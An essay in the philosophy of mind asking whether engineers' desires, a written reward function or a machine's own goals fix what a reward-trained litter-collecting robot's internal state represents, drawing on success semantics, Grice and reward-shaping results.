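# Can the intentions behind a reward function fix what a machine believes?

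## What would it mean for engineers' desires to fix what a machine believes?

A belief's content is what the belief is about and what would make it true or false. The belief that the tide is coming in, for example, is about the tide, and what the tide is doing makes it true or false. A theory of content tries to explain how a physical state, in a brain or anywhere else, comes to have content. On some of these theories, what a belief is about depends on the desires it helps to satisfy. These theories are hard to apply to machines that learn by reward. Such a machine has internal states that steer its behaviour in roughly the way beliefs steer a person's, but it may not desire anything, though its makers do. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) observes that AI systems, unlike humans, have makers whose own mental states already have content. How that content relates to the content of the machine's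 states is an open question. One possible answer is that the makers' desires determine what the machine's states are about, as the machine's own desires would have done.

### A robot on a beach

In an invented example, some engineers want to clear litter from a beach. They build a robot with a camera, a gripper and a bin that stands on a scale, and train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. A rule that recognises litter is hard to write and a rule about weight is easy, so they base the reward on weight. The robot gets a reward of 1 whenever an item adds at least 10 grams to the scale's reading, and 0 otherwise. After some weeks on a practice beach, the robot is good at its job. Its network now contains a state, S, that no engineer put there. S activates when certain objects appear on camera, and it causes the robot to pick them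 up.

Three things might determine whether S is about litter or something else: what the engineers want, the reward they wrote, and any goal the robot itself has. These can give different answers even for ordinary objects. The engineers want litter gone, but their reward counts grams. Suppose also that most of the heavy litter on the practice beach was drinks cans, and that training has left the robot with a goal of gathering shiny things. (Whether training can give a machine a goal is disputed; here it is only a supposition.) Now suppose S comes on in front of three objects.

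| S comes on at | If S is about litter | If S is about things of 10 g or more | If S is about shiny things |
|---|---|---|---|
| an empty drinks can, 15 g | right | right | right |
| a foil sweet wrapper, 1 g | right | wrong | right |
| a lump of driftwood, 200 g | wrong | right | wrong |

The robot does the same thing each time, so an onlooker can't tell from the three episodes alone which column to read. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), which is about people working with AI tools, makes a similar division. A system may act on its user's intent, on its own goals, or on an intent that observers attribute to the user and system together. The written reward doesn't fit in that list because it is a few lines of code and nobody's intent, but it needs a column here because it shaped the robot.

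### Content and error

The columns differ over when S is wrong. Many philosophers think a state that could not be wrong would not represent anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. The paper is the target, the thing the mental state represents on that occasion, and the content is *cat*. The state misrepresents the paper because its content does not match its target. On the beach, the driftwood is the target, and whether S misrepresents it depends on S's content.

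The same entry separates the question of why a state has the content it has from the question of why it counts as a representation at all. Someone could object that the robot's state S isn't a representation, just a link in a causal chain, like a cam in an engine. An account of S has to address that objection too, although most of the argument is about content.

S cannot be about whatever sets it off, because then anything that set it off would belong to its content and S could never be wrong. Content is also more fine-grained than any list of triggers. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, point out that a person can believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is harmless, even if Jones is the Mad Strangler. Similarly, if someone raked the robot's beach clear of stones and wood, the objects weighing at least 10 grams might be exactly the pieces of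 litter. S would then come on at the same objects whether it was about litter or about weight, but the two contents would still differ, because different things would make S wrong if the driftwood came back.

### What desire adds

A belief and a desire can have the same content, as when one person believes that the beach is clean and another wants it to be. If the beach is dirty, the belief is mistaken, whereas the desire is merely unsatisfied and the beach needs to change. Neither a belief nor a desire determines what someone does by itself. A walker who believes that the thing on the sand is a bottle may pick it up, step round it or photograph it, depending on what she wants. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) defines an intentional agent as something that can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.

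The idea that we can work out what someone believes from their actions and desires goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. In his half of Ramsey and Moore's *Facts and Propositions* (1927), he considered a chicken that avoids a certain sort of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. We might say that the chicken believes the caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that its actions are useful if, and only if, the caterpillars really are poisonous. More generally, any actions that are useful exactly when *p* is true might count as a belief that *p*. Ramsey proposed this tentatively, as he thought an exact analysis would be very difficult, and he turned at once to beliefs that people express in words, which interested him more.

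Later philosophers, chiefly J. T. Whyte, built a theory called success semantics on the remark. On this theory, a belief's content is the condition under which the actions it causes would satisfy the desires that help cause them. This replaces "useful" with "satisfies the desires", which makes little difference for a chicken with an interest in not being ill.

What the robot's state S represents depends heavily on which desire we assume. S causes gripping, and gripping succeeds or fails only relative to what somebody wants from it. If the desire is for a beach without litter, gripping succeeds when the object is litter. If the desire is for a higher reading on the scale, gripping succeeds when the object is heavy enough. Without any desire, success semantics assigns S no content.

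### Why the reward is not already a desire

Reinforcement learning may seem to have a desire to hand, since textbooks describe the learner as an agent that seeks reward. But the mechanism itself is plainer than that description. At each time step $t$ the robot's sensors deliver a situation $x_t$, made up of a camera image and the positions of the wheels and gripper. The *policy* is the rule by which the robot behaves: for each situation it gives the probability of each available action, $\pi(a \mid x)$. The robot acts, and the *reward function* assigns a number to what happened. If $w_t$ is the scale's reading in grams, the engineers' rule is

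$$R_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w_{t+1} - w_t \ge 10 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Driving towards a can earns nothing until the can lands in the bin, so the learning algorithm looks further ahead than the next reward. It works to increase the expected value of a running total,

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a can that reaches the bin at the next step adds 1 to the total, and a can that reaches it two steps after that adds 0.81. *Training* is a great many rounds of this, in which the algorithm keeps adjusting the network so that actions with high totals behind them become more probable. S is a by-product. Reward followed more often when the gripper closed on some objects than on others, and a state that told those objects apart pushed the totals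 up.

The robot does not need to represent reward or want it for any of this to happen. After training, the engineers can unplug the scale and delete the reward function, and the robot will keep clearing the beach, because its policy never took the scale as an input. So if the written reward fixes the content of S, it must do so through the training history. The robot has S because S did something the rule rewarded, and perhaps doing that is S's function. Philosophers call this kind of function etiological, and it does not depend on anyone's desires.

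A goal of the robot's own would be something more than a history of reward. There is a fair case that some AI systems have desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act, have both beliefs and desires on a wide range of accounts of each. But part of that case rests on the sentences in which these programs frame what they are doing, and the litter robot has no sentences. List would ask whether there are good explanatory reasons to view the robot as an agent. Those reasons would be weak if it only closed its gripper whenever S came on, and stronger if it also found its way round rocks and went back for what it had dropped. The robot may turn out to have no desires, or none that anyone can identify, but the engineers certainly have some.

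### Original and derived content

If the engineers' desires fill the gap, S gets its content from states that are not the robot's. It then has *derived content*, which a state or a mark has because of what other agents think, want or intend. For example, when a shopper writes "eggs" on a piece of paper, the marks are about eggs because she and other users of English use them that way. Her thought that she needs eggs seems different, because nobody had to assign it a meaning. On the usual view it has *original content*, which does not come from the content of anyone else's states. Philosophers such as John Searle and Jerry Fodor insist on this difference, but Dennett uses a shopping list to argue that the record in the shopper's brain has exactly the same status as the ink.

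Like the paper, machines seem to have meaning only because of how we use them. Feser (2010), explaining the views of the philosopher Fred Dretske, discusses a doorbell that rings when nobody has pressed the button. We can count the ring as a misrepresentation, but only because of what we use doorbells for. Dennett and Haugeland describe the same reaction to a chess computer. Its states are about positions on the board, and it even has the goal of beating its opponent, but people still feel that it has these only in the way a tool or toy does. They add that this is a persuasive theme and not really an argument.

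### Wanting an outcome and intending a meaning

The shopper intended her marks to mean eggs. The owner of a doorbell wants to know when someone is at the door, and may never have thought about what a ring means. Either attitude might be the source of a derived content, and the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose the engineers fit a red lamp to the bin and tell the beach crew that it lights up when the bin is full. They then intend its light to mean that the bin is full. They have a desire about the beach, but they have no such intention about S, because they do not know that S exists.

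H. P. Grice's work on meaning helps to distinguish these. *Meaning* (Grice 1957) begins with spots that mean measles. If the patient does not have measles, the spots did not mean measles, so this "natural" meaning leaves no room for error. Grice gave a different account of what people mean by their words and signs. As a bibliographical note from the publisher John Benjamins summarizes it, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to have some effect on an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. Wanting the effect is not enough. Teaching material from the Open University discusses Grice's example of handing Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being unduly familiar with Mrs X. Grice wants Mr X to conclude that there is something between Mr Y and Mrs X, and is happy for Mr X to see that he wants this. Even so, it would be odd to say that Grice *meant* it by handing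 over the photograph, because the photograph would have had its effect whoever supplied it. The lamp comes close to meeting Grice's condition, since the crew rely on what the engineers told them, but S does not, because it has only a gripper and no audience to recognize the engineers' intention.

*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that an engineer could put this right by opening up the network, finding S and announcing that it means litter. If someone produces a token and simply says that it stands for a chess piece, it represents a chess piece for us and not for the system. The announcement also wouldn't change what the robot does, since it would grip the same objects if the engineer had announced that S means seaweed.

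A desire for an outcome bears on S differently, through what the robot does. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) contains a useful parallel, the case of Roman concrete. The Romans wanted concrete that would withstand seawater, and theirs did because certain minerals in it formed plates that resist fracture. The Romans had no conception of these plates, but on the paper's account the minerals still had the function of forming them, because that was how they contributed to what the concrete was for. If that is right, people's purposes can settle what a part is for even when they have never heard of the part. The paper also uses function to explain content. On its account, an internal state of an AI system that has the function of carrying information about something represents that thing, and misrepresents it when it fails to carry the information. The function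 comes from the purposes of the people who design, deploy or use the system. This account is close to the proposal about S, but it explains content through information and function, while success semantics explains it through action and desire.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* also appeals to designers' intentions, but to explain what chatbots write rather than what goes on inside them. It claims that a chatbot's sentences have meaning and truth-value because its programmers designed it to produce true answers. A thermostat that displays 70.3 °F displays a truth in the same way, though it has no intentions. The designers intended both the thermostat's display and the chatbot's answers as signs for people to read. The engineers on the beach did not intend to make a sign, so if they give S a content, they must do so by wanting something.

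The engineers would have no special authority over what S is about. They could find S, label it "bottle detector" and be wrong, because its content would depend on when the gripping it causes gives them what they want. S would also not share the content of their desire, since they want a whole beach without litter, and S would be true, at most, when the object in front of the camera is litter.

The proposal concerns machines that have learned by reward and have no relevant desires of their own. The designers of such a machine wrote its reward function to satisfy some desire. Under the proposal, the content of one of the machine's internal states is the condition under which the actions that state causes would satisfy the designers' desire. This holds whether or not any designer intends the state to mean anything.

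## Can a belief get its content from desires that belong to someone else?

J. T. Whyte put success semantics into one sentence in 1990, and the proposal about the engineers keeps most of that sentence while changing whose desire it mentions. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, quotes the original: a belief's truth condition is whatever "guarantees the fulfilment of any desire by the action which" the belief and that desire would combine to cause. Spelled out for an agent with a belief $B$:

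> The truth condition of $B$ is the condition $p$ such that, for any desire $D$ of the agent's, if $B$ and $D$ would combine to cause an action, $p$ guarantees that the action fulfils $D$.

Someone who believes there is water in her flask will drink from it if she is thirsty, and empty it over a campfire if she wants the fire out. Both actions get her what she wants if there is water in the flask, so the content of her belief is that there is water in it.

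The formula uses the word "guarantees" because a false belief can succeed by luck. In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) describes someone who wrongly thinks that the four o'clock train leaves at five, but catches it because his watch is an hour fast. With an accurate watch, the same belief would have made him miss it. The condition $p$ must also be the weakest one that guarantees success, because otherwise "there is water in the flask and it is Tuesday" would qualify too.

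### Putting the engineers' desire into the formula

For the litter robot, the formula becomes:

> The truth condition of a machine's state $S$ is the condition $p$ that guarantees that any action $S$ would cause the machine to take will fulfil the desire the designers wrote the reward to satisfy.

Four clauses change and one stays.

| Whyte's formula | Rewritten formula |
|---|---|
| a belief | an internal state of a machine trained by reward |
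| any desire that the belief could act with | the one desire that led the designers to write the reward |
| the agent has the desire | the designers have the desire |
| the belief and the desire combine to cause the action | the state causes the action, with no desire in the machine |
| the truth condition guarantees that the action fulfils the desire | no change |

The remaining clause also needs some care, because the engineers want a whole beach without litter and no single grip can guarantee that. But because they want a clean beach, they also want each grip to take a piece of litter off the sand, and for the purposes of the formula, a grip succeeds when it does that.

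A rival formula uses the written reward instead of the desire, so "fulfils the designers' desire" becomes "earns a reward of 1". To compare the two formulas, suppose that S comes on at three objects on the practice beach, and that the robot gets each of them into the bin.

| Object | Litter? | Reward | S, if the designers' desire fixes content | S, if the written reward fixes content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
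| a 14-gram can | yes | 1 | true | true |
| a 60-gram pebble | no | 1 | false | true |
| a 3-gram crisp packet | yes | 0 | true | false |

Both formulas allow S to misrepresent things, so both pass a minimum test for a theory of content. They differ on whether the robot's mistake was picking up the pebble or the crisp packet. If the designers' desire fixes content, the robot mistook the pebble for litter, which is also what the engineers would say when they emptied the bin. If the written reward fixes it, the robot was right about the pebble and wrong about the packet, even though the engineers had hoped it would pick up the packet.

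That may look like a win for the desire, but the desire has an awkward result of its own. The reward for the pebble strengthened the link between S and the gripper, and the packet brought no reward at all. So if the desire fixes content, the robot's training encouraged it to act on a false state and gave it nothing for acting on a true one. This isn't incoherent. A careless teacher can tick wrong answers for a whole term without changing what the answers mean. But it does show that the designers' desire cannot get its hold on S from the rewards taken one by one, since they sometimes pull the other way. (How often they do so depends on how well the engineers wrote the rule.)

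### A desire that does not help to cause the action

In Whyte's theory, a desire is one of the causes of the action. Thirst and the belief about the flask together move the drinker's hand, and without the thirst it wouldn't move. The engineers' desire doesn't cause the robot's actions in this way. If they lost interest in litter at lunchtime, the robot would spend the afternoon gripping cans exactly as it did in the morning. It seems odd to judge an action by a desire that makes no difference to it.

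The best reply is that the engineers' desire had its effect earlier, through training. They wrote their rule because they wanted litter gone, and training by that rule linked S to the gripper. If they had wanted shells for a museum, they would have written a different rule, and S would have caused some other behaviour or never formed. Their desire therefore explains why S causes gripping at all, even though it does not help S cause gripping on any particular occasion.

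I think a defender of borrowed desires has to say this, but it turns success semantics into a different kind of theory. Whyte's formula concerns what a belief would cause, regardless of the past. Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, counts this as one of the theory's main advantages because it deals easily with "swampman", an imaginary exact physical copy of a living person that comes into existence by accident. Swampman has never learned anything, but he is disposed to do whatever the person would do, and on Whyte's theory that is enough for his beliefs to have content from his first moment.

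Suppose a random-number generator happens to produce the same numbers that training gave the litter robot's network, and somebody loads them into an identical machine. This "swamp robot" clears a beach equally well, but nobody's desire shaped the link between its state S and its gripper. Under the formula as rewritten to include the reply about training, its S has no content.

It is hard to deny that swampman has thoughts, since he would sit down and tell us about them. It is much easier to deny content to the accidental robot, just as we would deny it to scratches on a rock that happened to spell "eggs". But this comparison groups S with the scratches and the shopping list, which have no beliefs, and the proposal was meant to explain what a machine *believes*.

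History-based theories of content are not new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a family of them, the teleological theories, on which what a state represents depends on functions, and functions depend on what natural selection or some similar process selected an item for. Such theories have also been combined with success semantics before. Papineau (1993), in *Philosophical Naturalism*, defends a teleological theory of representation that accommodates the idea that truth guarantees success, and González de Prado Salas describes an earlier version of Papineau's theory as close to an evolutionary form of success semantics. But natural selection does not involve anyone's desires. In the beach example, either the engineers or their rule could be what did the selecting. The rule was nearer to the event, and it was what made the pebble count.

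Someone who appeals to history needs a reason to trace it back past the rule to the people who wrote it. One reason might be that the rule existed only to serve the engineers' desire, and that they would have rewritten it if they had found the bin full of pebbles. It is plausible that engineers who check their bins would have done this, but the claim is harder to support for engineers who train a robot, ship it and never look again. In that case, the written reward is the better candidate for what gives the belief its content.

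### One desire and a gripper that may jam

The rewritten formula also drops Whyte's "any desire", which the original relies on to isolate a belief's content. In Shojaeenejad's example, someone believes that the shop near his home is a bakery. When he wants bread, the belief leads him to go there, and the trip succeeds if the shop is a bakery, it is open, and he has about three dollars on him. When he wants a recipe for bread, the same belief leads him to ring a friend who works at the shop. The call succeeds if the shop is a bakery, the friend does work there, and people who work in bakeries know about recipes. Both actions need the shop to be a bakery, but their other conditions differ. Whyte considers every action that the belief could help to cause and keeps the success conditions they share. Nanay compares this to solving simultaneous equations.

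The robot provides only one equation. Let $L$ stand for "there is a piece of litter ahead" and $G$ for "the gripper works". Then

$$\text{gripping succeeds} \iff L \wedge G.$$

Nothing here justifies giving S the content $L$ and leaving out $G$. The content could equally be "there is litter ahead and the gripper works", which would make S false whenever the gripper jams, even with a can ahead. The written reward has the same problem, because a reward of 1 also depends on a working gripper and a working scale.

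Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, stresses the same feature of the theory for another purpose. To get a belief's truth condition from Whyte's formula, we need the contents of all the desires with which the belief could cause actions, not just one. In a sense S meets this requirement easily, since the engineers' desire is the only one it has. But the resulting content has hardly any detail. Shojaeenejad is stricter, and holds that because bacteria and tree rings lack a flexible stock of beliefs and desires, they do not represent specific features of the world in a way that allows for real error. By that standard, the robot is much closer to the bacteria than to the man who wants bread.

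People face a version of this difficulty too. In Nanay's example, someone truly believes that there are cookies in the kitchen cupboard, but does not know that the cupboard is locked. All his beliefs about the cookies are true, and he still gets none. Whyte answered that anyone who acts also believes that nothing stands in the way, so the failure is due to a false belief. Nanay thinks that this answer fails however we define the extra belief. If it is meant to be a belief that motivation requires, there is no such requirement, because it is enough not to believe that something is in the way, and people often try things that they expect may fail. If it is whatever belief would guarantee success when added to the rest, then true beliefs lead to success by definition, and the theory becomes empty. González de Prado Salas considers the charge of emptiness too quick, since we could still learn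 something about each belief by comparing different actions, but he objects that this comparison never ends.

The robot might borrow this belief too, since the engineers presumably thought that the gripper worked when they began training. $G$ could then be the content of their belief and $L$ the content of S. But the formula does not specify which conditions belong to the engineers and which to the robot. To divide them up, we would first have to decide that S is about litter, and the formula was meant to determine what S is about.

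A more promising reply gives S a second job. Suppose the engineers connect S to a radio, so that whenever it comes on, the robot marks the spot on a map that the beach crew use when they go out with sacks. The engineers want the marks to lead the crew to litter. If $T$ stands for "the transmitter works", there are now two equations:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{gripping succeeds} &\iff L \wedge G \\
\text{marking the map succeeds} &\iff L \wedge T
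\end{aligned}$$

Only $L$ appears in both, so the content no longer includes the gripper. This is an improvement, and it suggests that borrowed content becomes more precise as designers use a state for more purposes.

But comparing actions does not remove conditions that they all share. A flat battery stops both the gripper and the radio, so "the battery is charged" stays in the content. González de Prado Salas gives the example of a belief that the water in a pot is boiling, which might lead someone to cook pasta or to set a thermometer to 100 °C. Rotten pasta ruins only the cooking and salt in the water ruins only the thermometer reading, so comparison keeps both factors out of the content. Very low air pressure, however, ruins both actions. We can add a third action that low pressure does not affect, but then there may be an obstacle common to all three, and so on. He expects the problem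 to be worst for agents with few actions to compare, such as young children and animals. We could add actions that the agent is not in fact disposed to take, but different additions would give different contents, and we have no basis for choosing among them.

The defender might do better to accept the coarse content. González de Prado Salas allows that success semantics may work for what he calls instrumental beliefs, such as the belief that you can drink from a particular glass. For these, every obstacle is part of what the belief is about. S might have the content "gripping now will take a piece of litter off the beach", and S would then be false when the gripper jams. If the gripper worked, S would also be false at the pebble and true at the crisp packet. One objection is that if the engineers found the robot pawing at a can with a jammed gripper, they would fix the gripper and leave the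 network alone, which suggests that they think S was right about the can. For a robot this simple, that seems a tolerable objection.

### Nanay's narrower theory

Nanay himself responds to the trouble with obstacles by no longer applying success semantics to beliefs. He keeps it for what he calls *pragmatic representations*, the mental states that immediately precede and guide an action. To pick up an apple, a person has to represent where it is so that she reaches in the right direction, how big it is so that she opens her hand wide enough, and how heavy it is.

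Nanay argues that these states are not beliefs, using a demonstration from science museums. Visitors put on goggles that shift everything they see to the left, then throw a basketball at a basket. They miss at first but score after some practice. When they take the goggles off, they miss again until they readjust. According to Nanay, their beliefs about where the basket is do not change while they readjust, but something that guides the throw does.

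Nanay also weakens the guarantee of success. A correct pragmatic representation only has to make success more likely, but it must do so whatever else is going on in the agent's mind. When one action is part of another, as reaching for an apple is part of grasping it, the theory uses the largest action that a correct representation makes more likely to succeed in this way. The correctness condition of a representation $R$ is then the condition $C$ that raises this action's probability of success.

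This seems to suit a robot well. In *On the empirical psychology of success semantics for pragmatic representations*, Foxall and Pinheiro (2022) consider a robot that can grasp a cup. We might say that such a robot does not perform actions. If it does, then either some notion of mental representation applies to it, or actions do not need mental representations. They do not pursue the question further. Suppose that the litter robot does act, and that S is the state immediately before its grip.

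Another of Nanay's examples shows that what S represents on this theory is rather surprising. Judy wants to slap Archibald Leach, who is also Cary Grant. A representation that helps her slap Leach helps her equally to slap Grant, so it seems to correspond to two actions. Nanay counts them as one action for this purpose because the movement is the same. Judy's pragmatic representation covers the position of the man's face, its angle and its distance from her hand, but not who he is, which her beliefs and earlier intentions represent.

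A can and a pebble of the same size and shape are to the gripper what Leach and Grant are to Judy's hand. S would represent where a thing is and how to grip it, but not whether it is litter. So if the robot got a clean grip on the can, the pebble and the crisp packet, S was correct all three times, which agrees with neither column of the table. The engineers' desire doesn't help determine what S represents here, because a grasp succeeds or fails in the same way whether they want litter, shells or nothing at all.

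Someone could object that the robot's action is *collecting litter*, of which grasping is only a part. That description depends on the engineers' intentions, which may well make it true, but on Nanay's theory they would not put litter into the content of S. In Judy's case, the identity of the man comes from her own beliefs and intentions, and the robot has no beliefs or intentions of its own that could do the same for litter.

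The weaker guarantee does not get rid of the gripper either. Suppose that the object is where the arm reaches for it on eight occasions in ten, that the gripper works on nine in ten, that the two are independent, and that a grasp succeeds exactly when both hold. Write $H$ for "the object is where the arm reaches". Then

$$\begin{aligned}
P(\text{success} \mid H) &= 0.9 & P(\text{success} \mid \text{not } H) &= 0 \\
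P(\text{success} \mid G) &= 0.8 & P(\text{success} \mid \text{not } G) &= 0 \\
P(\text{success} \mid H \wedge G) &= 1 & P(\text{success} \mid \text{not } (H \wedge G)) &= 0
\end{aligned}$$

All three conditions raise the probability of success, so Nanay's definition does not determine which one is the belief's content. If we choose the one that raises it most, the content again includes the condition that the gripper works. González de Prado Salas illustrates this objection with a frog that shoots its tongue at a fly. The frog is more likely to catch the fly if the fly is where the frog aims, but also if it is slightly to the right of that spot, or somewhere in the same hemisphere as the frog. He argues that choosing the condition with the largest increase does not help, because a condition that also excludes gusts of wind and falling leaves will always raise the probability more than the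 fly's position alone.

### Desires that already have content

Even if all of these problems could be fixed, the account would still explain what S is about by appealing to a desire that is already about litter. Whyte hoped to explain content without assuming any, and the rewritten formula doesn't do that because it leaves the content of the engineers' desire unexplained.

This is true, and the defender can agree with it. The account is not circular, because the engineers' desire does not get its content from S. It explains how one thing comes to have content, given that something else has it. Nanay quotes Peter Godfrey-Smith, who distinguishes theories meant to explain all representation at once from more modest ones. Modest theories explain only the most basic kinds without presupposing content, and leave the rest to other theories that may presuppose it. The account of S could be one of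 these other theories, although an odd one, since the robot's state is much simpler than the desire it depends on.

Whyte could not reply in this way, because he had a circle to deal with. It is natural to say that the content of a desire is whatever its actions would bring about if the agent's beliefs were true. But if beliefs get their contents from desires, and desires get theirs from beliefs, neither can get started. In "The Normal Rewards of Success" (1991), he proposed that a few *basic* desires get their contents in another way. Chandler reconstructs the idea as follows. An outcome $O$ is what a desire $D$ is for if and only if

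1. there is an action $A$ such that $D$ causes $A$, $A$ causes $O$, and $O$ makes $D$ go away; and
2. when $D$ goes away like this, it becomes more likely that $D$ will cause $A$ in future.

A woman who wants chocolate goes to the fridge and eats some. Her craving stops, and she is more likely to go to the fridge the next time she has it. This reinforcement is needed to identify what she wants, because other things can also stop a desire. A glass of sour milk can end a desire for food, but it won't encourage anyone to drink sour milk the next time they are hungry. Shojaeenejad explains that the reinforcement need not actually happen, as long as getting the thing *would* reinforce the action, which is how swampman can want something in his first minute.

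Whyte thought that once we knew the contents of a few desires, we could work out the contents of the beliefs that act with them, then use those beliefs to fix the contents of further desires, and so on. He needed the later steps for desires such as the desire to be cremated, which can't go away by being satisfied because the person who had it is already dead by then. Chandler argues that the procedure stops almost at once. If a belief acts with a basic desire and no others, it cannot lead us to any new desires. If it also acts with other desires, we need to know their contents before we can find the belief's content, and we don't know them yet.

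The basic desires also pose a problem. Imitation cherries that taste exactly right will satisfy a craving for real ones, and will encourage the eater to get more from the same shop. Whyte therefore added that an outcome must go on satisfying the desire however much the agent's perception improves. Anandi Hattiangadi objects that we have to know what someone wants before we can say what would count as an improvement. Shojaeenejad partly agrees, arguing that the ability to tell real cherries from fakes is relevant only because the person wants cherries, and that the ability to tell microscopic events apart is irrelevant to that desire.

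The engineers' desire for a clean beach looks like one of the harder cases. Shojaeenejad describes an investor whose desire to be richer subsides when the numbers on her screen go up, although the fraudulent investment service is pocketing her money. In the same way, a screen that showed the beach as clean would make the engineers' desire subside and encourage them to build another robot, whatever state the beach was in. Their desire probably has to get its content by way of their beliefs, which Chandler thinks is impossible. If he is right, Whyte's theory does not explain how the engineers come to want what they want. They plainly do want it, so some other theory must explain it. The account of S can use that theory instead, because it requires only that the engineers' desire has a content, wherever that content came from.

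Whyte's conditions raise a different problem for borrowing, because S comes close to meeting them. During training, S caused gripping, and gripping took the object out of view, which switched S off. If the object was heavy enough, the reward then made S more likely to cause gripping again. S therefore resembles a basic desire for heavy things in the bin. If reward can give the robot a desire of its own, its beliefs would not need to borrow their content from someone else's desires.

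Anyone who still holds that the engineers' desire fixes the content of S has to separate ending a desire from strengthening a habit, which Whyte kept together. When the woman eats her chocolate, one event ends her desire and strengthens the habit that led her to eat it. On the beach, the engineers have the desire and the robot has the habit, and only the written reward connects them.

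## How much of what the engineers want does a reward function carry?

If the written reward is the engineers' only connection to the robot, it matters how much of what they want gets into it. A reward function can state what engineers want, but they also write rewards as tools for getting a learning algorithm to produce some behaviour, and those rewards need not describe that behaviour. A piano teacher, for example, may give a child a sticker for every scale without wanting to hear scales. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) mentions that a reward can define the task and can also supply "bread crumbs" that help the machine learn it.

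### A bird that eats more when eating earns less

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, separate two functions that are easy to confuse. A *fitness function* $F$ scores the whole life of a learning agent. They have evolution in mind, where fitness is something like reproductive success, but an engineer's measure of success, such as the number of pieces of litter removed by the end of the summer, can play the same part. The reward function $r$ is what the agent learns from along the way. The optimal reward is the one that leads to the highest fitness on average:

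$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\,[F(h)]$$

Here $E$ is an environment drawn from those the agent might face, and $h$ is the history of an agent that spends its life in $E$ learning from $r$. The formula doesn't require $r^*$ to resemble $F$. One candidate for $r$ is the "fitness-based" reward, which rewards whatever $F$ counts. The optimal reward can't do worse than this candidate, and it may do much better.

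In one of their experiments, a simulated bird lives on a grid of nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the far end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only when standing on the same square. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The bird learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it at every step, but the model doesn't include which corridors the bird has just checked. It therefore predicts worms where the bird has found them before.

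The researchers searched for the best reward of the form

$$r = \beta_F\,\phi_F + \beta_c\,\phi_c, \qquad \phi_c = 1 - \frac{1}{c},$$

where $\phi_F$ is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second term therefore rewards the bird for doing things that it hasn't done lately. The results are averages over 200 environments.

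| Reward | Weight on eating, $\beta_F$ | Weight on novelty, $\beta_c$ | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| none, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

When rewarded only for eating, the bird ate about one worm in its life, because it usually got stuck acting on its faulty model. It would have done better with no reward. The best reward gave novelty almost seven times the weight of eating. Anyone who saw only those two weights would probably guess that the designers wanted the bird to explore, though they judged it by how many worms it ate.

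The reward differs from the goal because the bird is a limited learner. Singh and colleagues point out that an agent with enough time, a suitable algorithm and a full view of its situation could learn to maximise fitness from a simple fitness-based reward. The gap also appeared with a different learner in their other experiment, where the agent had to open boxes to get food. In one condition there was no food for the first 10,000 steps. The best reward still favoured opening boxes during that time, so the agent already knew where they were and how to open them when the food arrived. Real robots also have short training runs and partial views, so their engineers have the same reason to reward things they don't ultimately want.

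### Rewarding steps that nobody wants for their own sake

The novelty reward works by changing what is best for the bird to do. Engineers often want to speed up learning without changing which behavior is best. Early in training, for instance, the litter robot would hardly ever get a can into its bin by accident, so the engineers might add a bonus for driving up to objects.

Such bonuses can go badly wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a report by Randløv and Alstrøm on teaching a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

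Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one kind of bonus is always safe. Choose any function $\Phi$, called a *potential*, that assigns a number to each situation. Whenever the machine goes from situation $x$ to situation $x'$, add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)$$

to its reward, where $\gamma$ is the discount from the running total $G_t$. Every policy that was optimal under the old reward is then optimal under the new one, and the other way round.

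The bonus for arriving somewhere cancels against the charge for leaving it. Over an endless run that starts in situation $x_0$, with $\gamma$ below 1 and a potential that stays within fixed limits, the bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(x_{t+1}) - \Phi(x_t)\big) = -\Phi(x_0).$$

This depends on where the machine starts, but not on anything it does, so it can't make one policy better than another.

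On the beach, let $\Phi$ be 1 when the robot is within reach of an object and 0 otherwise, and let $\gamma$ be 0.9. Driving up to a can earns a bonus of $0.9 \times 1 - 0 = 0.9$. Backing away earns $0.9 \times 0 - 1 = -1$, which counts as $-0.9$ because it comes a step later, so the robot gains nothing from the round trip. Suppose the engineers gave 0.9 for each approach but forgot the penalty for leaving. The robot could then rock back and forth in front of one can for a total of $0.9/(1 - 0.81) \approx 4.7$, while driving up once and putting the can in the bin would earn $0.9 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.8$. If every other object were very far away, rocking would be the better policy.

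Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may make a worse policy optimal unless we assume more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result and characterises all the changes that preserve the optimal policies. So any given behaviour is optimal under many reward functions, and some of those functions reward steps that no designer cares about.

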